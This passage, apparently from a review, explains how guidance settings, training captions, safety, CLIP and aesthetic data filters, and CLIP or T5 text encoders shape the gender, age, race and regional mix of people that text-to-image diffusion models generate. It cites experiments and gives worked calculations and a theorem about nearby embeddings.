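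*How I Met Your Bias* also tested a model trained on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. With weak guidance and few denoising steps, exceptions to this pattern were more common in the model's images than in the training data. With strong guidance, they were less common. The same trained model could therefore reduce or amplify the bias, depending on these settings.

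The number of steps also affected the gender balance in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For "A portrait photo of a lawyer", increasing the steps raised the share of men from 94.9% to 98.7%, which cut the share of women by about three-quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. An image-quality score soon stopped improving, but the share of men kept rising.

The researchers suspect that generating an image in only a few steps introduces numerical errors, which divert some images from the most common result. In their experiments with coloured digits, adding more fresh noise during generation produced more of the common combinations of digit and colour, but only at certain stages. They think an image heading for a rare combination is more likely to switch to a common one than the reverse. Fresh noise can't be the whole explanation, because the Stable Diffusion result came from a sampler that added none.

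An audit at one guidance setting can therefore misrepresent a model. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also argues for testing several and proposes a way to estimate the results without generating every image. Guidance could account for some of the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues still found after matching captions to prompts.

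### Machine-written captions

Developers now replace many web captions with machine-written ones. If gendered web captions explain much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion, this change could greatly increase or reduce apparent amplification.

If 25 of 100 training pictures of engineers show women, and a captioning model mentions gender equally often for men and women, then 25% of the pictures captioned without gender will also show women. An image generator that learned faithfully from those pictures would show women in 25% of its images for "an engineer", instead of the 10% that Stable Diffusion showed.

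A captioning model may have its own stereotypes. Suppose a dataset shows 75 male and 25 female engineers, and the model uses the word "engineer" for 80% of the men but only 40% of the women, describing the others as people in hard hats. The word then appears with 60 men and 10 women, so women are 25% of the engineers pictured but only 14% of those captioned as engineers. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (2024) examined gender bias in machine-enriched captions for COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and cautions against the trend towards more descriptive captions.

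Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) did something close to this to improve image quality. The researchers tuned a captioning model on 100 captions collected from people, then used it to relabel the training images. The new captions were more like real prompts than the web captions were. The engineer example suggests that this should reduce the mismatch, provided that the new captions don't mention gender more often for one group than the other.

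Controlled experiments have compared captions while keeping other parts of training the same. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) mixed synthetic captions with the original alt text, which improved image quality and the match between image and prompt. Zeng and colleagues found that five captions per image worked better than one, and that developers should crop an image before captioning it so the caption doesn't describe anything outside the frame. These experiments measured the quality of the pictures, not who appeared in them, so they don't show how captions affect demographic skew.

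Audits of finished models can't isolate the effect of captions, because developers changed much else along with them. Researchers could test the effect directly by training two generators on the same images, one with web captions and one with machine-written captions, and counting the men and women each produces for prompts that don't mention gender. A third generator, trained on web captions with all mention of gender removed, would show how much of any difference came from gendered wording.

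## How filtering the training images changes who is left in them

Before training, developers remove sexual and violent pictures from the corpus, then blurry, ugly or badly captioned ones. Any of these filters changes the mix of people if it removes one group's pictures more often than another's. Suppose women appear in a share s of the pictures of people, and the filter keeps a share w of women's pictures and m of men's. These last two numbers are the pass rates. Then:

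women's share after filtering = s × w / (s × w + (1 − s) × m)

How much a filter changes the mix of people in a dataset depends on the ratio between the rates at which it keeps images of each group. A filter that discards 5% of a dataset can therefore shift the mix more than one that discards 90% of the images from every group. If a filter keeps 90% of the images of men and 80% of the images of women, an even split becomes 47% women. Three such filters in a row, acting independently, would leave 41% women.

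### Safety filters

In 2022, OpenAI explained how it had removed sexual and violent images from the training data for DALL·E 2. It trained a classifier for each category, starting with a few hundred examples, and had people label the images that the classifiers were most likely to get wrong. It then set the classifiers to flag anything doubtful, because adding to what a model has learned is easier than removing it later. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and because they were so cautious, most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

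To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The filtered-data model produced less explicit content, as intended, but it also showed fewer women for some prompts. For the prompt "a ceo", the original-data model showed more men than women, and the filtered-data model showed almost only men.

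The two models differed only in their training data, so this is direct evidence that a filter can change who appears in the output. The size of the effect is unknown because OpenAI published no counts. With only one model of each kind, we also can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

OpenAI suggested two reasons why filtering removed a larger share of the pictures of women than of men. Even if the data contained equal numbers of men and women, more of the pictures of women might be sexualised, so an accurate filter would remove more of them. The classifiers might also be biased and flag harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men. Better classifiers would fix this bias but would still remove the sexualised pictures.

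Most of the removed images were false alarms, so biased classifiers could have skewed the data considerably, but OpenAI didn't report how many of those images showed women. Birhane and colleagues found sexual terms alongside words such as "Latina" in LAION-400M, which fits the first explanation. A safety filter would probably remove pictures of some groups of women from such data at especially high rates.

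OpenAI then looked for the same effect in the captions, which provided a separate check because the filters used only the images. After filtering, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. Both drops are larger than the 5% of images removed overall, which suggests that the filters removed a larger share of pictures of people than of other pictures.

These averages by themselves can't explain the result for CEOs. Suppose women appeared in 25% of the original pictures of CEOs. If the filters kept 86% of the women and 94% of the men, women's share would fall only to 23.4%. The filters may have removed female CEOs at a much higher rate than women in general, or training and guidance may have magnified a small change. OpenAI may also have looked at too few images to measure the difference well.

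### Making the remaining images count for more

OpenAI's remedy was reweighting, which makes some of the remaining images count more during training. In its example, a dataset has 100 photos each of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. That leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs, and a model trained on them would probably draw cats two-thirds of the time. To restore the even split, the developer can double the training penalty for errors on dog photos, which has the same effect as showing the model each dog photo twice.

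With real data, developers don't know in advance which features the filter has made rarer. OpenAI therefore had a classifier find them:

1. Draw equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that a given image came from the unfiltered dataset.
3. Give each image in the filtered dataset this weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

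If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered dataset, and therefore 0.2 of coming from the filtered one, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The classifier was trained on equal numbers of images from both datasets, so by Bayes' rule, images of this kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data. Each one that remains should therefore count four times.

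The formula also works for the cats and dogs. Dogs make up one-half of the unfiltered photos and one-third of the filtered ones, so their weight is (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5. The weight for cats is (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75. The 25 dogs then have a total weight of 37.5, the same as the 50 cats.

The classifier has to be fairly crude. Every image that passes the filter is in both the filtered and unfiltered datasets, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all the remaining images the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of CLIP's embeddings so that it would pick up broad categories of picture without classifying individual images with high confidence.

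OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights. On the prompts where OpenAI had noticed a bias, the output became much more like that of the unfiltered model. OpenAI also repeated the word count, giving each caption the same weight as its image. The changes in frequency for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, one up and one down, but the post lists the two words in an inconsistent order, so it is unclear which went up. Most of the other words that OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequency.

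Reweighting does not correct the bias in the original data. OpenAI aimed to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, which already showed more men than women as CEOs. Reweighting also does not replace the pictures that filtering removed. A weight of 4 counts the same picture of a woman four times, so it can restore a group's numbers without restoring its variety. It may also make the model more likely to copy heavily weighted images, since OpenAI found in the same project that its models tended to copy images that had many near-duplicates in the training data.

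The weights also depend on CLIP. If CLIP's embeddings contain little information about a feature that the filter has made rarer, the classifier can't correct for it. The word count is reassuring, but it describes the weighted data, not the people in generated images.

### Loosening the filters

For its next model, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI reported that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

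The card gives no figures for women before and after the change, but it reports that DALL·E 3 tended by default to show people who looked white, female and young. In these default images, the shortage of women that worried OpenAI in 2022 had therefore disappeared or even reversed. DALL·E 3 also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways, so the new filters may explain only part of this shift.

Stability AI had a similar problem with Stable Diffusion 2.0. It used a detector made by LAION, the organisation behind the image collection, to remove adult content from the training data. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), this "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users found it harder to generate people. Within weeks, the company loosened the filter, trained the model further on the new selection and released it as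 version 2.1.

Stability AI didn't say whether the first filter had removed more women than men. Gupta and Brown's audit found almost the same share of men in version 2.1 as in version 1.5. This doesn't rule out an effect from the filter, because version 2 also had a new text encoder, and the audit didn't include version 2.0, which had the stricter filter.

Safety filters can also change the age of generated people. In a controlled experiment, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found that removing images of children from the training data mostly made the people in the output look older.

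### CLIP-filtering

Quality filters remove far more than safety filters do. The best studied is CLIP-filtering, which keeps an image-caption pair only if the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings is above a threshold. The threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. For LAION-5B, LAION started with about 50 billion pairs and kept fewer than 6 billion. Because the score depends on CLIP's associations, the filter could favour pictures of some groups over others.

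Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured the effect of filtering on CommonPool, the raw web data behind the DataComp benchmark. They used a version with 12.8 million image-caption pairs, after a safety filter had already removed some content. They followed the benchmark's standard recipe and kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores.

To compare women and men, researchers ran Amazon's Rekognition software on 100,000 of the images and kept the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. Women's share fell from 41% to 38% because the filter kept about 29% of the male faces and 25% of the female ones. With this many faces, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

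Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that the filter removes a larger share of images from groups that are already underrepresented in the raw data. The pattern was similar when they divided the faces by age. Among people under 20, female faces were more common than male faces and passed the filter at a higher rate. Among people over 20, male faces were more common and passed at a higher rate, and older women had much lower pass rates than older men.

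LAION-5B, which went through the same kind of filter, has a similar age pattern. The filter may have strengthened it, but without the discarded pairs, nobody can tell how much of the pattern existed before filtering.

Hong and colleagues used CLIP itself to label each face's race. They compared the face's embedding with those of 597 people in the Chicago Face Database, who had stated their own race and gender, and chose the most common label among the closest matches. Black faces had the highest pass rate, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. Exclusion amplification would predict the highest rate for White people, who made up 66.8% of the labelled faces. White people remained the majority after filtering.

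These racial labels show how CLIP groups faces, and a person may group them differently. On a small set of held-out portraits from the same database, the method was right for 90.6% of portraits overall but only 65% of those of Latina women. Its gender labels give a slightly smaller gap between men and women than Rekognition's. The table shows some of the pass rates.

| Image-caption pairs | Pass rate |
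|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| Caption in English | 48% |
| Caption in another language (calculated) | about 20% |
| Caption with "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Male face | 28% |
| Female face | 25% |
| Black man's face | 35% |
| Black woman's face | 29% |

Image-caption pairs whose captions mention women passed the CLIP filter twice as often as the average pair, but pictures of women passed less often than pictures of men. This can happen because many pictures of women have captions that don't mention them, such as the name of a dress. A caption like "A woman in a red dress" is more likely to pass because it describes the picture better and is in English, the language CLIP was trained on.

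If CLIP-filtering is more likely to keep images whose captions state gender, it would also widen the mismatch Seshadri and colleagues found between captions and prompts, though Hong and colleagues didn't test this.

They found that the filter could strengthen stereotypes. For each common word, they compared how often captions passed the filter when they also had a word for a woman, such as "she", and when they also had a word for a man. Captions with "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed much more often with a word for a woman, while those with "technology", "career" or "person" passed much more often with a word for a man. Even if a corpus had equal numbers of captions about men and women in technology, this filter would keep more of those about men.

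Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. CLIP was never trained to detect offensive text, so a ban on certain words can't be the reason. Hong and colleagues left "black" and "white" out of their analysis because these words mostly described clothes in the captions.

### Languages and websites

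The filter's largest effect may be on which parts of the world the pictures come from. English captions made up 35.5% of the total before filtering. With 48% of them passing the filter, they would make up about 57% afterwards. Spanish, Dutch, French and other Western European languages had the next highest pass rates, and less common languages generally had lower ones.

Hong and colleagues got a similar result when they used web addresses and server locations to trace images to countries. Among images with English captions, the gap between Western and other countries was smaller but did not always disappear. CLIP's bias toward English therefore explains much of the Western advantage, but perhaps not all of it.

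Pictures from stock photo sites passed the filter at a higher rate than those from any other type of website, 20 percentage points above the next type. Stock photographs often show models posing in tidy versions of a job, with captions that help customers find them. A generator that learns "nurse" mainly from such pictures may depict nurses the way stock photo agencies do.

The way websites caption pictures could also explain the differences between groups. If pictures of older women come more often from sites with careless captions, even an unbiased filter would remove more of them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from bias in CLIP. They would need to compare pictures that have equally good captions and differ only in the person shown.

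Either way, filtering clearly reduced women's share of this collection, from 41% to 38%. The effect on generated images is less certain, because Hong and colleagues did not train an image generator. The drop might have a similarly small effect on the output, or training might enlarge it, as may have happened with GLIDE.

### Aesthetic filters

Many developers also discard images that a scoring network rates as unattractive. The most influential open scorer is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small network that uses an image's CLIP embedding to predict how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images with scores of at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images from this selection. Developers also use aesthetic scorers to tune models and rank generated images.

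Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined which captions were more common among the roughly 625,000 images with scores of at least 6.5. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log(share of images with the word that score at least 6.5 / share of all images that score at least 6.5)

A positive PMI means that images whose captions contain the word reach the top group more often than average. "Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity terms tested. Images whose captions mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims reached the top group less often than average. Images with captions about Christians, Hindus or Buddhists reached it more often than those with captions about Jews or Muslims.

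The top group had 15,706 captions that mentioned women, but only 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", nine with "transgender" and none with "non-binary". A model fine-tuned on this subset would have almost no examples from which to learn those words.

Captions with terms for Asian and African people reached the top group more often than captions with "Caucasian", "European" or "Latino". As Taylor and colleagues note, captions rarely mention that a person is white, so the few that do may be unusual. The difference therefore isn't good evidence that the scorer gives higher scores to Asian and African faces. To test that, researchers would have to label the people in the pictures, as Hong and colleagues did.

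Taylor and colleagues compared the top group only with the rest of the 1.2 billion images, all of which had already scored at least 4.5. Their results therefore show which pictures get the highest scores, but not which pictures the first cut-off removed. This limit matters because developers use different thresholds. *FlowTok* (2025), for example, kept images scoring above 5 for the main training and above 6 for fine-tuning.

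The scorer was trained on ratings from a fairly narrow set of people. About 60% of its 428,632 training images came from an English-language photography contest site, whose members had rated them. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures, mostly rated by a few dozen enthusiasts, and 18 volunteers rated the rest of the training images. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the scorer alone and chose how to combine the three sets by what looked best to him.

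Taylor and colleagues see the preference for pictures of women as a continuation of the "male gaze" in Western art, in which women appear as something for men to look at. That is plausible, but the preference could also come from where the pictures were published. About half of the top group came from 25 websites, many of them sites where photographers and artists show their work. If portraits of women are especially common there, and the captions often include the word "woman", a scorer that simply gave higher scores to professional photographs would produce the same result.

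### When filters pull in opposite directions

Safety filters seem to remove more pictures of women than of men, while filtering for high aesthetic scores favours images whose captions mention women. A developer who uses both might keep a reasonable number of pictures of women but a narrow range of them, with few plain snapshots and none of the most sexualised pictures. This might help explain why generated people are so good-looking, but Taylor and colleagues didn't train a generator, so this explanation is still a guess.

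Text filters show a similar conflict. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on web pages that mention real people. A widely used list of forbidden words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Two quality filters, which keep text that resembles trusted sources, removed a larger share of the mentions of Western men than of Western women. The stricter one removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women.

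Google used the word list to clean the training text for T5, which some image generators use as their text encoder. Removing those pages could have affected what T5 learned about women, but Stranisci and Hardmeier measured only the effect on the text.

### What models learn from filtered data

Two groups at Google DeepMind trained encoders similar to CLIP, not image generators, on data with and without such filters. They mostly tested whether the encoders recognised objects and places.

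*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) studied the common practice of keeping only English captions. The researchers trained some encoders on images with English captions and others on image-caption pairs from around the world, with the captions machine-translated into English. Since all the captions were then in English, any difference between the two groups came from what the pictures and captions were about. Each encoder processed 10 billion pairs during training, and the researchers trained three of each kind to check that the differences were not due to chance.

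| Test | English pairs only | Worldwide pairs, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western pictures | 70.4% | 68.2% |

The English-only encoders tended to mistake non-Western landmarks for Western ones, labelling the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower, for example. They were also worse at recognising objects in poor homes. The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households was 32.5 percentage points with English pairs and 27.4 with worldwide ones.

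Developers who judged a filter by its ImageNet score would therefore keep it and never notice that it worsened performance elsewhere. Pouget and colleagues avoided this trade-off by training encoders on worldwide data first, then briefly on English data. These encoders could match the English-only ones on the standard tests and still do better on the more diverse ones.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested CLIP-filtering by training encoders on three English datasets of 5 billion image-text pairs each. CLIP selected the first dataset, another classifier selected the second, and the third was a random sample. The CLIP-filtered dataset gave the best results on Western-oriented tests, but both filtered datasets gave worse results than the random sample on tests of cultural diversity. Because all three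 datasets were the same size, the filters must have lowered the cultural diversity results by changing what was in the data.

This makes it more likely that filters also narrow what image generators learn about the world, but it gives little evidence about who appears in their pictures. Pouget and colleagues stress that recognising objects from many cultures is different from avoiding social stereotypes.

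Wang and colleagues tested for gender bias in encoders trained on data without any quality filter. These encoders matched random ImageNet pictures to the label "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time. Increasing the data from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs made no real difference. Dropping the quality filters alone would therefore not remove the gender bias, because raw web data already produces a strong one.

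### Filtering in newer models

Developers of recent models still use the same kinds of filter. *HiDream-I1* (2025) removed images using LAION's adult-content detector and aesthetic scorer, and also discarded watermarked, low-quality and heavily compressed pictures. The same developers filtered the training images for their next model, *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), in a similar way. This time they tried to preserve a variety of visual styles when filtering for aesthetics, but they don't mention trying to preserve variety among the people pictured.

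Deduplication, which removes near-identical pictures, is also standard and can remove much more data than a safety filter. For DALL·E 2, it removed almost a quarter of the data, compared with 5% for the safety filters. If some groups appear more often in widely copied pictures, such as stock photos or portraits of celebrities, deduplication would reduce their share. OpenAI trained one model with the duplicates and one without, and found that people slightly preferred the images from the model trained without them. It didn't report whether the two models differed in the people they showed.

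The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares two generators trained with the same network, text encoder and settings. One learned from a deduplicated LAION collection with new captions, and the other from a version that had gone through an additional filter. The additional filter made the images worse overall and nearly destroyed the model's ability to write legible text, so the developers left it out. They reported only image quality and how well the models followed prompts, but they could also have measured the filter's effect on gender, race and age by generating a few thousand pictures of people with the two models.

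Outsiders can rarely calculate a filter's pass rate, because they need the pictures it removed as well as those it kept. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) points out that developers usually don't publish details of their training data. Hong and colleagues could audit the CLIP filter only because DataComp's creators had released the data from before it was applied. *MONET* (2026), a new open dataset for training image generators, doesn't include the images that its filters removed, but its creators kept web addresses that researchers can still use to find them.

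## How CLIP and T5 text encoders carry associations into images

The text encoder's associations can affect every picture, because the denoiser receives the prompt only as embeddings. If the embedding of "nurse" lies closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse", a denoiser that draws similar pictures for similar embeddings will draw mostly women for "nurse".

### Where "nurse" lies

In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang measured these distances in CLIP. They compared the embedding of each of 12 occupations with the embedding of the same word preceded by "male" or "female". The table shows the cosine similarities for six of the occupations.

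| Occupation | Similarity to "male" version | Similarity to "female" version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 | +0.052 |
| architect | 0.957 | 0.924 | +0.033 |
| doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 | +0.015 |
| librarian | 0.962 | 0.951 | +0.011 |
| hairdresser | 0.951 | 0.958 | −0.007 |
| nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 | −0.022 |

The order of the occupations follows familiar stereotypes, but nine of the 12 are closer to "male", including librarian and teacher. If images reflect these embeddings, a generator that uses this encoder might show too many men even in jobs held mostly by women, as the older versions of Stable Diffusion do.

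Kuchlous and colleagues also compared how far CLIP's embeddings of 146 professions lean towards men or women with the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images of those professions, and found a mild correlation. They used CLIP to label the images too, so some of the correlation may come from the labelling. *FAIRT2V* (2026) reports a stronger correlation in text-to-video models, based on the CLIP embeddings of 16 occupations and 100 videos for each. It concludes that the text encoder is the main source of the bias, but this correlation can't establish the cause.

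### A theorem about nearby prompts

Kuchlous and colleagues prove that an embedding can force a skew if it is close enough to one group. They measure the difference between two prompts' pictures by total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if the prompts produce the same pictures equally often and 1 if their pictures never overlap. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. The denoiser has limited sensitivity. If two embeddings are a distance d apart, its predictions for them differ by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number.
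2. The groups are distinct. The TV between "male nurse" and "female nurse" is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number.

Let T be the length of the denoising process. The theorem then says:

if distance("nurse", "female nurse") ≤ ε / (√T × L),

then TV("nurse", "female nurse") ≤ ε and TV("nurse", "male nurse") ≥ 1 − 2ε

A model counts as balanced if each group makes up at least a chosen share v of the pictures. In this framework, that means a total variation distance of at most 1 − v from that group's prompt. The number ε must be less than half the smallest such share.

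Suppose we want at least 40% of each gender, and set ε to 0.05, T to 4 and L to 5. The embeddings of "nurse" and "female nurse" must then be within 0.05 / (2 × 5) = 0.005 of each other. The proof goes as follows:

1. At any moment, the denoiser's predictions for the two prompts differ by at most 5 × 0.005 = 0.025.
2. Girsanov's theorem, a result about random processes, turns these small differences into a limit on how far apart the finished pictures can be. The limit is T × (L × d)², or 4 × 0.025² = 0.0025, on a scale called Kullback–Leibler divergence.
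3. Pinsker's inequality converts this into TV, which is at most √(0.0025 / 2), or about 0.035. That is below 0.05.
4. "Male nurse" and "female nurse" are at least 0.95 apart. Since "nurse" is within 0.05 of "female nurse", it must be at least 0.90 from "male nurse".

This model can't be balanced, because balance would have required a distance of 0.60 or less from "male nurse". If "female nurse" produces 99% women, "nurse" must produce at least 94% women.

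### Why real embeddings are too far apart

Kuchlous and colleagues call the closeness requirement extremely strong. Their own CLIP figures suggest that no common occupation meets it.

For embeddings of length 1, distance is √(2 − 2 × similarity). "Nurse" is therefore 0.23 from "female nurse" and 0.31 from "male nurse", so the two gendered prompts are at most 0.54 apart. A denoiser that generates clearly different people for "male nurse" and "female nurse" has to be fairly sensitive to differences of that size. The same sensitivity lets it produce different images for "nurse" and "female nurse".

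By the proof's first three steps, the generator's sensitivity, √T × L, must be at least 0.95 / 0.54 for the pictures from the two gendered prompts to be 0.95 apart. The theorem then applies only if "nurse" is within about 0.03 of "female nurse", and the actual distance is eight times that. Even with the largest ε that the theorem allows for two genders, just under 0.25, the distance limit would be only 0.18. The other 11 occupations fail this test too. These figures are only a rough guide to a real generator because they use one embedding for the whole prompt, while Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives one for each word or word fragment.

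The theorem therefore explains the mechanism without showing that it operates in any model people use. The paper concludes that balanced output requires an unbiased embedding, but the theorem supports only the narrower claim that an embedding extremely close to one group rules out balanced output. If the embedding leans less strongly toward one group, as CLIP's does, a denoiser could still learn to produce an even split.

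A text-to-image model can produce biased pictures even if its text embeddings are unbiased. If an encoder assigned every word a random list of numbers, so that "nurse" was no closer to women than to men, a denoiser trained on captioned pictures in which 80% of the nurses are women would still learn to draw mostly women when given the numbers for "nurse". *LightFair* (2025) found more bias in Stable Diffusion's pictures than in its text embeddings, which suggests that the denoiser adds to the encoder's bias.

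### Balanced pictures, biased words

Kuchlous and colleagues tested whether embeddings alone can cause a skew by training a small diffusion model from scratch on equal numbers of images of men and women. The 36,000 images included 6,000 of men and 6,000 of women in each of three categories: nurses, philosophers and people in general.

The researchers generated the training images with Stable Diffusion because real photographs would have differed in many ways besides gender. Everyone in them was white with black hair. All the nurses wore blue scrubs in a hospital, and all the philosophers wore tweed jackets in a library.

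They used word2vec text embeddings trained on news articles because earlier research had documented their gender bias in detail. In that research, "nurse" was the second most female-leaning occupation and "philosopher" the fourth most male-leaning. The model learned each picture under several words, so a picture of a female nurse was an example of "woman", "nurse" and "person". What the model learned about "woman" could therefore carry over to "nurse", whose embedding was nearby.

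The model then generated 170 images for each of the three prompts. Two reviewers discarded those with no recognisable person, an unclear gender or the wrong occupation, and agreed on a gender for the rest.

| Prompt | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Usable images | Women in training images | Women in generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.255 | 0.441 | 109 | 50% | 59.6% |
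| person | 0.534 | 0.547 | 139 | 50% | 50.4% |
| philosopher | 0.290 | 0.176 | 130 | 50% | 44.6% |

For both occupations, the generated images skewed toward the gender closer to the occupation's text embedding, while images for "person", whose embedding is about equally close to both genders, stayed evenly split. This is the best evidence that an encoder can skew the output by itself, because the training images did not associate either job with a particular gender.

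The effect is modest, however, and the samples are small. The 95% margin is about 9 points for each occupation, so the true share could be barely above half for nurses and exactly half for philosophers. The 15-point difference between the two is more certain because it exceeds its own margin of about 13 points.

The experiment also used only one trained model. Face generators trained on balanced photographs without any text have come to produce more faces of one gender too, so perhaps female nurses were easier for this model to generate. Training a second model with the embeddings of "nurse" and "philosopher" swapped would show whether the embeddings caused the skew. If they did, that model should generate mostly male nurses. The reviewers also discarded 36% of the nurse images, compared with 24% of the philosopher images, and they had to know the prompt to judge whether the occupation was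 right. Either could have affected the counts.

It is less clear what this means for a large generator, because the images were only 64 by 64 pixels and the model's vocabulary was five words, each with one fixed embedding. CLIP learned from pictures as well as text, and its embeddings depend on the whole prompt. A denoiser trained on hundreds of millions of captions also has far more examples of "nurse", so it can rely less on that word's similarity to "woman". The influence of a biased embedding might then shrink for common words but remain for rare ones.

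### What an encoder learns from its own data

If encoders carry bias into images, the encoder's training data matters as well as the denoiser's. The balancing experiments by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed that changing CLIP's training data changes its gender associations. However, developers mostly choose between ready-made encoders. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a private dataset, while version 2.1 uses an encoder from OpenCLIP, an open project that trains similar models on LAION's images.

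*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. It measured how closely each model associates groups, such as young and old people, with pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. In a statistical model that also included the network's design, its size and the amount of training data, only the choice of dataset had a significant effect on these associations.

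The baseline was CC12M, a dataset whose creators replaced people's names in the captions with a generic word. Relative to CC12M, the effect was nearly the same for OpenAI's data (0.351 standard deviations) and LAION's (0.333). It was largest, at 0.608, for a dataset selected by a neural network trained to pick useful image-caption pairs.

But the tests also measure whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than insects, and musical instruments more than weapons. A model that represents the world well should show these associations. Ghate and colleagues found that better-performing models had stronger associations of this kind, so the high score for the carefully filtered dataset may partly reflect a better encoder. Even the gender test counts a model as more biased if it associates women with pleasant things, which has little to do with whether it depicts them as engineers.

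A direct comparison of OpenAI and LAION needs encoders of the same size. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares a small OpenAI encoder with a much larger LAION one, so size could explain any difference. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compares models with the same network and the same number of training pairs, 400 million. It measures how often each model gave a crime-related label to photographs of people from the FairFace and PATA collections. The table shows the relative gap between groups. A gap of 1 means one group got the label twice as often as the other. For race, the table gives the average gap over all pairs of groups.

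| Photographs | Encoder | Gender gap, OpenAI data | Gender gap, LAION data | Race gap, OpenAI data | Race gap, LAION data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | small | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| FairFace | large | 0.23 | 2.18 | 5.28 | 2.76 |
| PATA | small | 1.09 | 1.86 | 3.59 | 0.69 |
| PATA | large | 0.20 | 3.10 | 1.54 | 2.18 |

The LAION encoder has the larger gender gap in three of the four rows and the smaller race gap in a different set of three. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that LAION data improves gender fairness and worsens racial skew.

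Relative gaps can also mislead when a label is rare. On FairFace, the large LAION encoder gave about 3% of people a crime label, and the OpenAI encoder gave one to about 13%. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the LAION encoder's relative gap of 2.18 means it gave a crime label to roughly 4.6% of one gender and 1.4% of the other. The OpenAI encoder's gap of 0.23 means it did so for about 14.3% and 11.7%. The absolute differences are both around 3 percentage points.

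More data doesn't reliably help either. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared encoders trained on 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs, using portraits from the Chicago Face Database. With the larger dataset, large encoders became 65% more likely to label a Black man as a criminal and 69% more likely to label a Latino man as one. Small encoders became 20% and 47% less likely to do so, respectively. Al Sahili and colleagues likewise found that more LAION data widened the large encoder's racial gap on both sets of photographs, while the small encoder's results were mixed. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* found that only models trained on the largest dataset reproduced people's impressions of traits that can't be seen in a face, such as trustworthiness.

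All the photograph tests use both halves of CLIP, the image encoder and the text encoder. An image generator's denoiser gets its prompt only from the text encoder, and the two encoders can hold different associations. In tests by Ghate and colleagues, CLIP models associated pleasant things with older people when the comparison used only images, but with younger people when it used only text. A CLIP model that often labels photographs of Black men as criminals might therefore not make a generator draw criminals as Black men. These studies also don't show whether replacing OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP would change who appears in the generated images.

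### CLIP or T5

T5 learned from text alone, so it differs from CLIP more than two versions of CLIP differ from each other. Text often reveals a person's gender through pronouns but rarely mentions that a person is white, whereas a photograph shows both. T5 therefore plausibly associates jobs strongly with gender but less strongly with race. The denoiser learns from images, so it could supply the racial associations itself even if T5's are weak.

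Testing this would mean training the same denoiser on the same images twice, once with each encoder, and counting the people in the output. Saharia and colleagues came close when they trained versions of Imagen with T5 and with CLIP. Human judges preferred the T5 images on a set of difficult prompts, but the researchers did not report who appeared in the images. The Lens team did not report this either when it compared language encoders.

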